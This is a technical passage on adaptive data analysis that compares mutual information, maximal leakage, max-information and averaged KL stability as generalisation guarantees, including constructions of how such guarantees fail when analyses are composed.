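Substituting κn for the mutual information in the generalisation bound gives √(κ/2), as Pinsker's inequality did for KL stability. Both methods also give the same bound for the earlier example of 10,000 answers from 20,000 records with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05. The mutual information between the data and all the answers together is at most 100 nats, so the bound is √(100/40,000) = 0.05.

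Pure differential privacy gives κ = ε²/2. The ratio of the two output probabilities stays between e^(−ε) and e^ε and averages 1 under the second distribution. The divergence is largest when the ratio takes only those two extreme values, where it equals ε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is at most ε²/2. So I(S; Y) ≤ ε²n/2, and the expected error is at most ε/2. For ε = 0.05 and 10,000 records, these bounds are 12.5 nats and 0.025, and the error bound is about half the one from the swapping argument. Changing all n records one after another gives a weaker bound on the mutual information, εn, which is 500 nats.

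When δ > 0, no general bound of this kind holds, because an algorithm may publish the whole dataset with a tiny probability, which makes the mutual information infinite on continuous data.

Low mutual information does not imply differential privacy. *Learners that Use Little Information* (Bassily, Moran and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of learning a point function, which equals 1 at a single point of the domain and 0 elsewhere. Its algorithm picks at random among the point functions that fit the data, and the output reveals at most 2 bits of information about the data. Any pure differentially private learner that outputs a point function needs more records as the domain grows.

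In other cases the information bound is much weaker than the bound from TV stability. For example, an algorithm might receive 10,000 records drawn uniformly from a million possible values and publish all of them with probability 0.01. The mutual information between data and output is then 1% of the dataset's 138,155 nats, or 1,382 nats, which bounds the expected error by 0.26, while TV stability bounds it by 0.01.

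### Rare failures

Small mutual information limits the probability of a large error only weakly. Consider any event that involves the dataset and the output together, such as an error above α. Suppose that for each fixed output, an independent dataset produces the event with probability at most δ. Let p be the probability of the event when the output comes from the same dataset. By the data-processing inequality, I(S; Y) is at least the KL divergence between a coin with probability p and one with probability at most δ. That divergence is at least p·ln(1/δ) minus the entropy of the first coin, which never exceeds ln 2. Rearranging gives

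p ≤ (I(S; Y) + ln 2)/ln(1/δ).

Bassily, Moran and colleagues prove this inequality in bits, with 1 in place of ln 2. With 10,000 records, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that a fixed query has an error above 0.1 at about e^(−200). If an algorithm reveals 6.9 nats about the data, the mutual-information inequality bounds its probability of such an error at (6.9 + ln 2)/200, or about 4%.

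For an analyst who chooses from a list of 1,000 queries, a union bound puts the probability of an error of 0.1 below 10^(−83). But for other algorithms that reveal the same 6.9 nats, the probability is close to 4%. One example uses an enormous list of random yes/no queries, each true for about half the population. Each query has probability about e^(−205) of a sample average above 0.6, so a list somewhat longer than e^205 almost certainly contains one that does this. Naming that query takes about 206 nats. An algorithm that names one with probability 3.3% and otherwise prints nothing reveals about 6.9 nats on average, and it has an error of about 0.1 in one run in 30.

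Applied to the generalisation error, the inequality becomes

Pr[error > α] ≤ (I + ln 2)/(2nα² − ln 2).

The number of records needed for a failure probability β therefore grows in proportion to 1/β rather than ln(1/β). With I = 6.9 and α = 0.05, a failure probability of 5% requires about 31,000 records. Making 2,500 answers reliable together requires a failure probability of 0.00002 for each, which takes about 76 million records. For that same probability, a union bound over the 1,000 queries requires about 3,700.

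Xu and Raginsky reach a similar result with the monitor argument. Running 1/β independent copies of the algorithm multiplies the information by 1/β, and the required number of records becomes

n = (2/α²)·(I/β + ln(2/β)).

They point out that this is logarithmic in 1/β when I is small enough, but the condition is severe. The second term dominates only when I is below β·ln(2/β), which is 0.00023 nats at β = 0.00002.

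The same weakness appears in hypothesis testing. Suppose an analyst uses an output that reveals 6.9 nats about the data to choose a test, and wants the chance of a false discovery to stay below 5%. Mutual information alone guarantees this only if each test uses a significance level of about 10^(−66). A choice among 1,000 tests reveals at most 6.9 nats, and for that choice the Bonferroni correction requires a level of only 0.05/1,000.

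Bassily, Moran and colleagues prove that the dependence on failure probability cannot be improved in general. They construct a deterministic algorithm that reveals only a constant number of bits, yet with probability at least 1/n outputs a classifier with a generalisation error of at least 1/2. Every record in their example has the label 1. The construction uses about 2^n/n subsets of a very large domain, each containing at most half of it, chosen so that the whole sample falls inside at least one subset with probability between 1/n and 4/n. When it does, the algorithm outputs the classifier that is 1 on the first such subset and 0 elsewhere. This classifier is right about every record in the sample but wrong about at least half the population. Otherwise the algorithm outputs the classifier that is always 1, which is correct.

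Naming the subset takes at most about n bits, but the algorithm names it with probability at most 4/n, so the average number of bits stays bounded. For constant information and an error of 1/2, the tail bound is also of order 1/n, which matches the example up to a constant. A separate example, based on learning an arbitrary function on d points, covers the dependence on I and α.

### Maximal leakage

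A stronger measure can rule out these rare failures. Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019), in *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage*, use a quantity from computer security and information theory. For finite sets of datasets and outputs, it is

L(S→Y) = ln Σ_y max_s Pr[Y = y | S = s],

where the maximum covers all datasets that can occur. Equivalently, e^L is the largest factor by which seeing Y can raise the probability of guessing any fact about S correctly. In the earlier example, an algorithm prints the value of a fair coin with probability 0.6 and the opposite value otherwise. Seeing the output raises the chance of guessing the coin from 0.5 to 0.6, so the leakage is ln 1.2, or 0.18 nats. The mutual information is 0.02 nats. Leakage is never smaller than mutual information, and it never exceeds the logarithm of the number of outputs.

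The bound on bad events follows almost directly from the formula. The probability of an event is a sum, over outputs y and the datasets s that would make y bad, of Pr[s]·Pr[y | s]. Replace Pr[y | s] by its maximum over datasets. What remains for each y is the probability that an independent dataset makes y bad, which is at most δ. Hence

p ≤ e^L · δ,

and for the generalisation error of a query,

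Pr[error > α] ≤ 2·exp(L − 2nα²).

When L is zero, the formula is exactly Hoeffding's inequality for a query fixed in advance. For a choice among 1,000 queries, e^L is at most 1,000, so the formula gives the union bound and the figure of about 3,700 records above. It also gives the ordinary correction for hypothesis tests. Smith had already stated a similar guarantee for the same quantity in 2017, calling it expected log-distortion. Smith contrasted this guarantee with the much weaker one from mutual information.

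Averaging over datasets is what allows mutual information to stay small when an algorithm fails rarely but badly. Leakage takes the maximum over datasets before it sums over outputs, so such failures can dominate it. The publishing algorithm above shows the difference most clearly:

| Algorithm | Mutual information (nats) | Maximal leakage (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Report the highest of 1,000 interchangeable queries | 6.9 | 6.9 |
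| Publish 10,000 records with probability 0.01 | 1,382 | 138,151 |
| Publish 10,000 fair coin flips, each correct with probability 0.5125 | 3.1 | 247 |
| Answer 10,000 queries on 20,000 records with Gaussian noise of 0.05 | at most 100 | up to about 22,000 |

The last two rows show the drawback of this protection. The coin-flip algorithm satisfies pure differential privacy with ε = 0.05, and it reveals very little on average. Esposito and colleagues prove that pure differential privacy implies leakage of at most εn, and the coin-flip algorithm's leakage is about half that. Leakage therefore grows in proportion to ε, whereas mutual information grows with ε². As a result, their tail bound is useful for private algorithms only when ε is below 2α², or 0.005 at α = 0.05. The earlier theorem of Dwork and colleagues allows ε up to α/2, or 0.025.

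Maximal leakage does not depend on how likely each possible dataset is, which weakens its bounds for noisy averages. The average of 20,000 records is rarely far from the population mean, but it could lie anywhere in [0,1]. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ therefore leaks about ln(1 + 1/(σ√(2π))) nats per answer, or 2.2 nats at σ = 0.05. For queries about separate features, whose averages can take any combination of values, the total leakage is the sum of the leakage from each answer. Keeping the total for 10,000 such answers below the exponent 2nα² at α = 0.05 takes about 4.4 million records, compared with 20,000 for the KL stability bound on average error. Maximal leakage gives exponential tails but loses the √k saving from noise.

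There are also measures between the two. Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019), in *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage*, study a family called Sibson mutual information, I_r, which equals ordinary mutual information at order r = 1 and maximal leakage at r = ∞. For orders above 1, it is enough to have

n ≥ (1/(2α²))·(I_r + ln 2 + (r/(r − 1))·ln(1/β)).

The dependence on β is logarithmic for every fixed r above 1, but its coefficient grows as r approaches 1, from 2 at r = 2 to 101 at r = 1.01. At r = 1 the coefficient is infinite, so the method gives no bound. I_r is smaller at lower orders, so the best order depends on the algorithm and β.

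Maximal leakage composes adaptively. If a first algorithm leaks at most L₁, and a second leaks at most L₂ for every fixed first output y₁, the pair leaks at most L₁ + L₂. Leakage depends on the distribution of the dataset S only through which datasets are possible. Seeing y₁ can rule out datasets but can't make an impossible one possible, so the bound L₂ still holds after the analyst has seen y₁. For each pair of outputs, the maximum of Pr[y₁ | s]·Pr[y₂ | s, y₁] over datasets s is at most the product of the two factors' separate maxima. Summing this product first over y₂ and then over y₁ gives at most e^(L₁ + L₂).

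Approximate max-information is a high-probability version of worst-case mutual information. Esposito and colleagues say that maximal leakage shares properties with it, including adaptive composition, and they find leakage easier to calculate.

### Several outputs from the same data

For mutual information, the chain rule gives an exact total for k outputs:

I(S; Y₁, …, Y_k) = I(S; Y₁) + I(S; Y₂ | Y₁) + … + I(S; Y_k | Y₁, …, Y_(k−1)).

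Xu and Raginsky apply mutual information to procedures such as selecting a model and then fitting it on the same data. Russo and Zou describe the total information revealed by the answers as a budget. The analyst sets the budget in advance, subtracts the information each answer reveals, and stops when none is left.

When the statistics are jointly normal, each with standard error s, and answer j carries Gaussian noise of standard deviation s·j^(1/4), that answer reveals at most 1/(2√j) nats about its statistic, given everything before it. The first k answers then reveal at most √k nats in total, which is 100 nats for 10,000 answers. After those 10,000 answers, the bias of the next statistic the analyst selects is at most s√200, or about 14 standard errors, and the noise in its answer has a standard deviation of about 10 standard errors. Without noise, an analyst can reach a bias of order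 √k standard errors, or about 100.

The assumption of joint normality matters because every term after the first is conditional on earlier outputs. Conditioning on earlier answers never increases the variance of a jointly normal statistic, so later answers cannot reveal more than the first, but this is not guaranteed for other data.

For KL-stable algorithms, adding the stability parameters before converting them to a bound on mutual information avoids the problem. If the two algorithms have parameters κ₁ and κ₂, the pair has parameter κ₁ + κ₂, and the conversion to (κ₁ + κ₂)n nats requires only that the original records be independent. This does not work for an algorithm guaranteed only to reveal little about independent records. Even if that guarantee holds for every fixed value of y₁, it does not bound I(S; Y₂ | Y₁), because the records need not be independent once y₁ is known.

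## Guarantees that fail when analyses are combined, 2015–2018

An algorithm that reveals almost nothing about a random dataset on its own can reveal all of it when run after another harmless algorithm. Suppose a dataset has 100 records, each a string of 40 fair coin flips, for a total of 4,000 bits. A hash algorithm outputs 20 bits. The first is the parity of the records' first bits (0 if an even number of them are 1, and 1 otherwise), the second is the parity of their second bits, and so on. A second algorithm, the publisher, takes the dataset and a 20-bit string. It prints the whole dataset if the string equals the dataset's hash, and otherwise prints nothing.

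Each algorithm is fairly safe by itself. There are 2^20 possible hashes, so by a union bound, a query chosen from the hash has an error above 0.3 with probability at most about 3%. For any fixed string, the publisher prints the dataset, which is about 4,000 bits, with probability 2^(−20), so its output contains about 0.004 bits of information about the dataset on average.

Now the analyst runs the hash algorithm and gives its output to the publisher. The string always matches, so the publisher prints the dataset. The query "is this record in the list?" then has a sample mean of 1 and a population mean of at most 100/2^40, or about 10^(−10). The separate guarantees add up to 20.004 bits, but the two algorithms together reveal all 4,000 bits.

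### Records that are no longer independent

The chain rule still holds in this example. The hash gives 20 bits of information about the dataset, and the publisher's output gives another 3,980 once the hash is known. The mistake is to use 0.004 bits for that last term, because that figure is an average over all datasets, of which only one in 2^20 matches a fixed string. The chain rule requires an average over the datasets that remain possible after the analyst has seen the hash, all of which match.

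In those remaining datasets, the records are not independent. If the parity of the first bits is 0, for example, anyone who knows the first bits of 99 records can work out the first bit of the last one. Any 99 records are still uniform and independent, so the dependence exists only among all 100, which is what the publisher checks. A guarantee that assumes independent draws from D therefore covers the publisher only until the analyst sees the hash.

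If the analyst had fixed the publisher's string in advance, the two outputs together would have revealed at most 20.004 bits. Two algorithms that run separately on the same data, without seeing each other's outputs, never reveal more together than the sum of what each reveals alone. The failure for mutual information therefore requires adaptivity.

The publisher is not TV stable for any τ below 1, because changing one record can switch it from printing nothing to printing everything. The figure of 0.004 bits also depends on D being uniform. If D gives probability 1/2 to each of two records that differ in their first 20 bits, half of all datasets have a hash of all zeros, and with that string the publisher reveals about 50 bits. But the same failure can happen even when the second algorithm is differentially private and has a guarantee for every D. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) constructed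 such a case in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing*, and stated the result in terms of max-information, a measure that does compose under the right conditions.

### Max-information

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, introduced max-information to combine guarantees from differential privacy with guarantees for short outputs. Let T be a dataset with the same distribution as S but independent of the output Y. The β-approximate max-information between S and Y is at most m nats if, for every event O,

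Pr[(S, Y) ∈ O] ≤ e^m · Pr[(T, Y) ∈ O] + β.

An event that has a small probability p for an independent dataset therefore has probability at most e^m·p + β for the dataset that produced the output. When β = 0, this is equivalent to requiring that no output raise the probability of any dataset by more than a factor of e^m.

An algorithm has max-information at most m if this bound holds for every distribution over datasets, including those with dependent records. With that requirement, composition is easy to prove. Take β = 0 first, and suppose that one algorithm has max-information at most m₁ and that another has at most m₂ for every fixed first output y₁. Seeing y₁ multiplies the probability of a dataset s by at most e^(m₁). The result is a new distribution over datasets. Its records may be dependent, but the guarantee for the second algorithm covers it anyway, so seeing y₂ multiplies the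 probability by at most another e^(m₂):

Pr[s | y₁, y₂] ≤ e^(m₂) · Pr[s | y₁] ≤ e^(m₁+m₂) · Pr[s].

With slack, the proof needs one more step. For an event O, let g(s, y₁) be the probability that (s, y₁, Y₂) lies in O when Y₂ is computed from a separate dataset drawn from the conditional distribution of S given y₁. The second algorithm's guarantee bounds the probability of O by the average of min(e^(m₂)·g(S, Y₁), 1), plus β₂. The cap at 1 is valid because a conditional probability cannot exceed 1. Since the capped function lies between 0 and 1, the first algorithm's guarantee bounds its average by e^(m₁) times the average with S replaced by the independent dataset T, plus β₁. The pair of outputs therefore has max-information at most m₁ + m₂, with slack β₁ + β₂.

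The proof applies the first algorithm's guarantee only to the original distribution of the data, so if the records start out independent, that guarantee need only hold for independent records. The proof applies the second algorithm's guarantee to the distribution of the data conditional on y₁, so that guarantee must hold for all distributions.

Dwork and colleagues proved bounds for short outputs and for pure differential privacy. Rogers and colleagues added one for differential privacy with δ > 0:

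| Algorithm | Bound for every distribution over datasets (nats) | Bound for independent draws from D (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Output of b bits | b·ln 2 + ln(1/β) | the same |
| Pure ε-differential privacy | εn | ε²n/2 + ε√(n·ln(2/β)/2) |
| (ε, δ)-differential privacy | no useful general bound | of order ε²n + n√(δ/ε) |

For 10,000 records, ε = 0.05 and β = 0.001, the two bounds for pure differential privacy are 500 nats and about 22 nats. In the last row, the slack β is e^(−ε²n) plus a term of order n√(δ/ε), so the bound is useful only when δ is far below ε/n².

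Rogers and colleagues wanted these bounds for hypothesis tests, which the theorems about accurate averages don't cover. If the null hypothesis is true, a p-value is uniform between 0 and 1. They show that some change to a single record can then move it by at least about 0.37/√n, which is too much for the existing theorems on low-sensitivity queries to give a meaningful guarantee. Max-information still applies because it limits the probability of any event, including a false discovery. To keep that probability below 5%, the analyst has to test at the much stricter level (0.05 − β)/e^m, which is about 10^(−11) for the figure of 22 nats. With the bound for δ > 0, the analyst can run quadratically more tests for the same correction, because ε then grows only with the square root of their number.

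### A private algorithm in the wrong position

In the construction of Rogers and colleagues, the dataset has n records, each a fair coin flip. The construction uses an error-correcting code, a set of n-bit strings called codewords, any two of which differ in at least t positions. In a linear code, a string is a codeword if r particular parities of its bits are all 0. Requiring a different pattern of r parities shifts the whole code without changing the distances between codewords. Every possible dataset therefore belongs to exactly one of these codes, identified by the dataset's r parities.

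The first algorithm outputs the dataset's r parities. The second, a decoder, takes any r-bit string and finds the codeword nearest to the dataset in the corresponding shifted code. It counts the positions where the dataset and the codeword differ and adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to the count. If the noisy count is below log₂(1/δ)/ε, the decoder outputs the codeword; otherwise it outputs nothing.

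For every fixed string, the decoder is (ε, δ)-differentially private if t = 8·log₂(1/δ)/ε + 1. If two neighbouring datasets have the same nearest codeword, their distances to it differ by at most 1, and the noise hides that difference. If their nearest codewords differ, both datasets lie roughly halfway between codewords, so each is about t/2 from its nearest one. This distance is four times the threshold, and the noise brings it below the threshold with probability less than δ.

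A random dataset is almost never close to a codeword of a code fixed in advance, so for a fixed string the decoder outputs nothing with probability at least 1 − 2δ. But if the string contains the dataset's own parities, the dataset is a codeword, so its distance is 0 and the decoder outputs the dataset with probability at least 1 − δ.

With a million records, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10^(−6), the distance t is about 320. Rogers and colleagues take r = 3t·log₂(n), which is about 19,000 parities. The first output is therefore less than 2% as long as the million-bit dataset, and the decoder then releases the whole dataset.

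Since each record is a single bit, no statistical query has a large error here, even for someone who knows the whole dataset. Other functions of the data do overfit, such as the fraction of positions in which the dataset agrees with the released list. This fraction is 1 for this dataset but would be about 1/2 for an independent one. It changes by at most 1/n when one record changes, so it is a low-sensitivity query.

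The failure doesn't occur if the analyst runs the decoder first, with a string fixed in advance, and then computes the parities. The records are still independent when the decoder runs, so its output has max-information of at most 1 bit, with slack 2δ. The parities are a short output, so their bound holds for every distribution of the records, whatever the decoder printed. Together the two outputs have max-information of at most about 19,150 bits, with slack 3 × 10^(−6). When the parities are computed first, the max-information is at least 999,999 bits, even with slack just under 1/2.

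A purely private algorithm could safely run in either position, because its bound of εn holds for every distribution. The difference comes from δ. To extend the guarantee to datasets that differ in many records, we change one record at a time, and each change multiplies the accumulated slack by e^ε and adds another δ. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10^(−6), the slack passes 1 after 27 changes, and the guarantee no longer restricts the output. Two codewords are at least 320 changes apart, so the decoder can treat them completely differently and still satisfy the definition.

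The idea of using a code goes back to Anindya De, who showed in 2012 that a differentially private algorithm can reveal a lot about a dataset drawn from a set of codewords. The records in such a dataset are dependent from the start, but Rogers and colleagues showed that a short first output can turn independent records into data of this kind. The risk arises when an analyst runs a differentially private algorithm after one that is safe for some other reason. A sequence made up only of differentially private algorithms is not affected, because differential privacy composes.

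### Post hoc generalisation

Another approach is to make the desired conclusion itself the definition. Rachel Cummings and colleagues did this in 2016, under the name robust generalisation. Nissim, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limits of Post-Selection Generalization*, call it post hoc generalisation. An algorithm satisfies it with parameters α and β if, for every D and every analyst who sees only the output Y, the query q that the analyst chooses satisfies

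Pr[|q(S) − q(D)| > α] ≤ β.

The analyst may know D and have unlimited computing power. Post-processing preserves the property, because the definition covers anything anyone could do with the output.

Some algorithms that are far from differentially private satisfy this definition. For example, an algorithm might publish the first 1,000 of a million records. The other 999,000 are independent of the output, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them as it would for a fixed query. The published records can add at most 0.001 to the error, and the total stays below 0.004 except with probability one in a million.

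Post hoc generalisation does not compose, as a simple pair of algorithms shows when the second may see the first one's output. Suppose there are 10,000 records, and the first algorithm prints the first 100. The second takes any list of 100 records as an extra input, and prints the whole dataset if the list equals the first 100 records in order. For a fixed list, the second algorithm's probability of an error above 0.1 is less than one in 1,000, whatever the data distribution D. The list has a reasonable chance of matching only if D gives nearly all its probability to a single value, and then even the full dataset offers little to overfit. But when the list is the first algorithm's output, the second algorithm always prints the whole dataset.

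Unlike the hash example, this pair has a guarantee for every D, and the records remain independent after the first output. However, they are no longer identically distributed, because the first 100 are now fixed while the rest are still random draws from D. A guarantee for independent draws from a single D therefore does not cover them either.

### Records encrypted by their own order

Nissim and colleagues prove a stronger failure, in which each algorithm takes only the dataset as input and never sees another's output. Each algorithm satisfies post hoc generalisation with nearly the best possible parameters, but their combined outputs reveal every record.

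The main component is an algorithm called Encrypermute, which encrypts some of the records using the order of others as the key. It first checks that all n records are distinct, and prints a random number if they are not. Otherwise it works in three steps:

1. It takes the first k records and finds which of the k! possible orders they are in. This gives a number r between 0 and k! − 1.
2. It writes the next few records as a single number m in the same range.
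3. It outputs c = m + r, reduced modulo k!.

With k = 3 there are six orders, numbered 0 to 5. If r = 4 and m = 5, the output is (4 + 5) mod 6 = 3. Someone who knows the first three records in order can work out that r = 4 and subtract it from 3, modulo 6, to recover m = 5. For anyone who doesn't know the order, all six values of r are equally likely, so an output of 3 is compatible with every m.

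The output is independent of the unordered sample, meaning the collection of records without their positions. Independent draws from D are equally likely to arrive in any order, so every order of the first k records is equally likely, even to someone who knows the full collection and which records are in the encrypted positions. So r is uniform, and c is too, whatever m is. The sample average of a query depends only on the collection, so a query chosen from c has the same error bound as one fixed in advance.

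The output depends on the ordered sample. When the records are distinct, c is a deterministic function of their values and positions. With k = 1,000 and a D under which duplicates are very unlikely, c carries about 8,500 bits of information about the ordered dataset. For a million records, the mutual information bound on the expected error is then 0.054, although the true expected error is zero.

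The full construction starts with an algorithm that publishes the first records outright, then adds copies of Encrypermute with increasing k. Suppose the dataset has a million records of about 100 bits each, drawn uniformly, and the first algorithm publishes 1,000 of them in order. These 1,000 records are the key to the first copy of Encrypermute, which encrypts the next 25. The analyst decrypts them and then knows 1,025 records in order, which are the key to the next copy. Each copy extends the known part of the dataset by 2.5%, so about 280 copies are enough to reveal all the records. The query that equals 1 on those records and 0 elsewhere has a sample mean of 1 and a population mean of about 10^(−24).

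In general, the number of algorithms grows in proportion to log n. Under differential privacy, the parameters grow at most linearly with the number of algorithms, but under post hoc generalisation alone they can grow exponentially. Shuffling the records before each run would stop this particular attack, because the published order could not be used as a key for the next run, but the definition of post hoc generalisation does not require it.

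Nissim and colleagues also show that two algorithms are enough if the analyst has limited computing power. Encrypermute needs many copies because a perfectly secure key must be at least as long as the message. A pseudorandom generator can stretch a short random key into a long string that no efficient program can distinguish from random bits. In the example with a million records, the order of the first 1,000 gives a key of about 1,250 bits. The generator stretches this key to the 99.9 million bits needed to encrypt all the other records together. Publishing the first 1,000 records is safe on its own, and so is publishing the encrypted remainder if the analyst can't break the generator. An analyst with both outputs can recover the whole dataset.

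### Stability on average over datasets

*On-Average KL-Privacy and its equivalence to Generalization for Max-Entropy Mechanisms* (Wang, Lei and Fienberg, 2016) replaces the worst-case bound of KL stability with an average over datasets drawn from D. For a given D, on-average KL-privacy measures the expected KL divergence between A(S) and A's output after a fresh draw from D replaces one record of S.

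For one family of algorithms, this quantity is exactly equal to the average generalisation error. These algorithms choose an output h with probability proportional to

exp(−Σℓ(x_i, h) − r(h)),

where ℓ(x_i, h) is the loss of h on record x_i and r(h) is a penalty that does not depend on the data. Suppose a fresh record x replaces x₁. Apart from a normalising constant, the logarithm of the ratio between the old and new probabilities of h is ℓ(x, h) − ℓ(x₁, h). The constants have the same average before and after the replacement, so they cancel. What remains is the expected loss on a fresh record minus the expected loss on a record in the sample, which is the generalisation error.

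With a scale factor on the loss, this family includes the usual mechanisms that add Laplace or Gaussian noise. Wang and colleagues tested the result on two simulated problems, the mean of 100 truncated normal draws and a simple linear regression. After rescaling, their measure, on-average KL-privacy, matched the generalisation error, while the worst-case ε of differential privacy was orders of magnitude larger than their measure. On-average KL-privacy therefore describes a single analysis much more precisely than differential privacy does.

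Wang and colleagues claim that their notion composes adaptively. In their lemma, if the first algorithm has parameter κ₁ and the second has parameter κ₂ for every fixed output of the first, the pair has parameter κ₁ + κ₂. But Feldman and Steinke describe the same kind of average and state that it does not compose adaptively.

A noisy version of the hash example shows that Feldman and Steinke are right. The noise is needed because the original algorithms have infinite KL divergence. The hash algorithm now prints the true hash with probability 1/2 and a random 20-bit string otherwise. If the publisher's input string matches the hash, the publisher prints the real dataset with probability 1/2. In all other cases it prints a random list of 100 records. For uniform records, the hash algorithm's parameter is about 6.9 nats, and the publisher's is about 0.0013 nats for every fixed string. When the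 publisher receives the noisy hash, the divergence for the pair is about 700 nats instead of 6.9, and the pair reveals the dataset in a quarter of all runs.

The proof by Wang and colleagues fails at the step where it replaces the average over first outputs with the worst first output for each dataset, then averages over datasets. This step needs a bound on the average of the maximum, but the lemma assumes only that the average is small for each fixed output. In the noisy hash example, the divergence for any fixed string averages 0.0013 nats over datasets, because very few datasets match that string. But for each dataset, the divergence at the dataset's own hash is typically about 1,386 nats.

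The addition rule holds when the second algorithm does not use the first one's output, because the KL divergences then add for every pair of datasets, and so do their averages. On-average KL-privacy therefore composes when the analyst plans all the analyses in advance, but not when later analyses depend on earlier results.

Maxim Raginsky and colleagues proposed a related notion in 2016 based on mutual information. As Feldman and Steinke describe it, the measure is the information that the output gives about one record when the others are known, averaged over the n records:

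(1/n)·Σ I(Y; S_i | S_(−i)),

where S_(−i) is the dataset without record i. The definition requires a bound only for product distributions, and Feldman and Steinke say that this is why it does not compose adaptively. Conditional mutual information, a later measure, does not compose adaptively either.

The pair of algorithms that exchange a list of 100 records can reveal far more than their separate guarantees add up to. With 10,000 records of 40 bits each, printing the first 100 reveals at most 0.4 bits per record on average. For any fixed list, the list-checking algorithm reveals less than 0.2 bits per record, whatever distribution the records are independently drawn from. Together, the two algorithms reveal all 40 bits of every record when the records are uniform, although the two bounds sum to less than 0.6 bits per record.

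Feldman and Steinke repaired the definition by requiring the bound to hold for every distribution over datasets. The list-checking algorithm is not stable under the new definition, because it reveals an average of 39.6 bits per record when the first 100 records are fixed to match the list and the rest are uniform.

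## Averaged KL stability and the mechanisms it supports, 2018–2023

MI stability is hard to check directly, because it has to hold for every distribution over datasets, however the records depend on one another. Feldman and Steinke therefore introduced a condition on individual datasets that implies it, average leave-one-out KL stability, or ALKL stability. An algorithm A has this property with parameter ε if, for every dataset s of n records,

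(1/n)·Σ KL(A(s) ‖ A(s_(−i))) ≤ ε,

where s_(−i) is s without record i. In place of A(s_(−i)), one may use the output of any stand-in, meaning any algorithm that reads only the other n − 1 records. The stand-in appears only in proofs, so nobody has to run it.

The definition differs from differential privacy in three ways. It is based on deleting a record rather than replacing it with an arbitrary one. It bounds the average effect over a dataset's n records, rather than the effect of each record. It measures the effect by KL divergence, which averages over outputs, whereas differential privacy bounds a probability ratio for nearly all outputs. The bound must still hold for every dataset, including those that D would never produce.

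Every KL-stable algorithm A is ALKL stable with the same parameter, because the algorithm that stands in for A on the dataset with one record missing can insert a fixed record and then run A. Pure differential privacy with parameter √(2ε) also gives ALKL stability with parameter ε.

### Why it fails as privacy but still limits overfitting

Suppose each of 10,000 records takes one of a million values, and an algorithm publishes the first record. Whoever supplied that record has no privacy. The algorithm isn't KL stable for any κ, because changing the first record makes the divergence infinite. ALKL stability instead compares the algorithm with a stand-in that lacks one record, and averages the divergence over all the records. A stand-in that lacks the first record can publish a uniformly random value, which gives a divergence of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. Deleting any other record has no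 effect, so the average is 0.0014 nats.

Feldman and Steinke note that, because of the averaging, the definition allows both an algorithm that protects everyone well and one that protects n − 1 people very well but exposes the last. That makes it unsuitable as a definition of privacy. One exposed record hardly affects generalisation, though, because an analyst who knows it can raise a query's average on a sample of 10,000 by at most 1/10,000. An analyst can make a query overfit badly only by using information about many records, and then the average KL divergence is large too.

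### Composition on a fixed dataset

Suppose A has parameter ε₁. A second algorithm B reads the data and A's output y₁, and has parameter ε₂ for every fixed y₁. Fix a dataset s. By the chain rule, deleting record i changes the joint distribution of the two outputs by a KL divergence of

KL(A(s) ‖ A(s_(−i))) + E[KL(B(y₁, s) ‖ B(y₁, s_(−i)))],

where the expectation is over y₁ drawn from A(s). Now average over i. The first term averages to at most ε₁. In the second term, y₁ has the same distribution for every i, so one can hold y₁ fixed and average over i first. That average is at most ε₂ for this dataset and this y₁, so the pair has parameter ε₁ + ε₂.

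On-average KL-privacy failed because it averages over datasets, which this proof never does. In the noisy hash example, the publisher's ALKL parameter is at least about 6.9 nats, compared with its average of 0.0013, because the ALKL bound must also hold for the few datasets that match the publisher's string.

The direction of the divergence also matters. If A(s_(−i)) came first, y₁ would come from the run without record i, so its distribution could differ between records and one could no longer average over i with y₁ held fixed. Averaging the probability ratios of differential privacy over records has a similar problem, because the output with the worst ratio can be different for each record. Feldman and Steinke say that such a notion does not appear to compose adaptively.

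### From stability to mutual information

Let S have any distribution over datasets, with dependent records or not. As in the proof for KL stability, the information that the output Y gives about record i once the others are known is the average KL divergence from A's output distribution to a mixture over the values that record i might still take. Replacing the mixture with any other distribution R can only increase this average, by exactly KL(mixture ‖ R). The stand-in's output distribution is one possible R, because it does not depend on record i. Therefore

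I(Y; S_i | S_(−i)) ≤ E[KL(A(S) ‖ A(S_(−i)))].

The ALKL bound holds for every possible value of S, so averaging the right-hand side over i gives at most ε. ALKL stability with parameter ε therefore implies MI stability with the same parameter, for every distribution over datasets.

MI stability also composes adaptively. By the chain rule, the information two outputs give about record i is the information from y₁ plus what y₂ adds once y₁ is known. The second algorithm's guarantee still applies once y₁ is known because it covers dependent records, unlike the version of MI stability restricted to product distributions. Algorithms that are MI stable but not ALKL stable can therefore be chained.

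If the original records are independent, the bound on total information follows as it did for KL stability:

I(S; Y) ≤ Σ I(Y; S_i | S_(−i)) ≤ εn.

This last step does need the records to be independent. Suppose a dataset is all 0s or all 1s, with equal probability. Anyone who knows the other records already knows record i, so every term in the sum is zero. Yet an algorithm that prints the first record reveals ln 2 nats about the dataset. As with KL stability, the analyst must therefore add up the stability parameters before converting the total to mutual information.

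Adding up mutual information directly would require a bound for every distribution the data might have, conditional on earlier answers, and Feldman and Steinke show why such bounds are poor. If a query's sample average is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the answer carries Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, the answer reveals about 0.11 nats, however many records there are. Under the stability method, the same answer adds at most 1/(2n) nats to the final total for n records, or 0.0000005 for a million.

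### Noise scaled to the sample variance

Differentially private mechanisms scale their noise to the range of a query, but many queries vary much less than their range allows. For example, two similar classifiers predict differently on few records, and many features in sparse data are nearly always zero. For such queries, this noise can be far larger than ordinary sampling error.

Feldman and Steinke's algorithm scales the noise to the standard deviation of the query in the sample. For each query, it computes the sample mean μ and the sample variance σ², and returns μ plus Gaussian noise with variance

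max(σ²/t, 1/T), where t = n·√(2·ln(2k)/k) and T = n²/k.

Bassily and Freund had studied this kind of noise in 2016, but their analysis gave no better dependence on k than naive methods.

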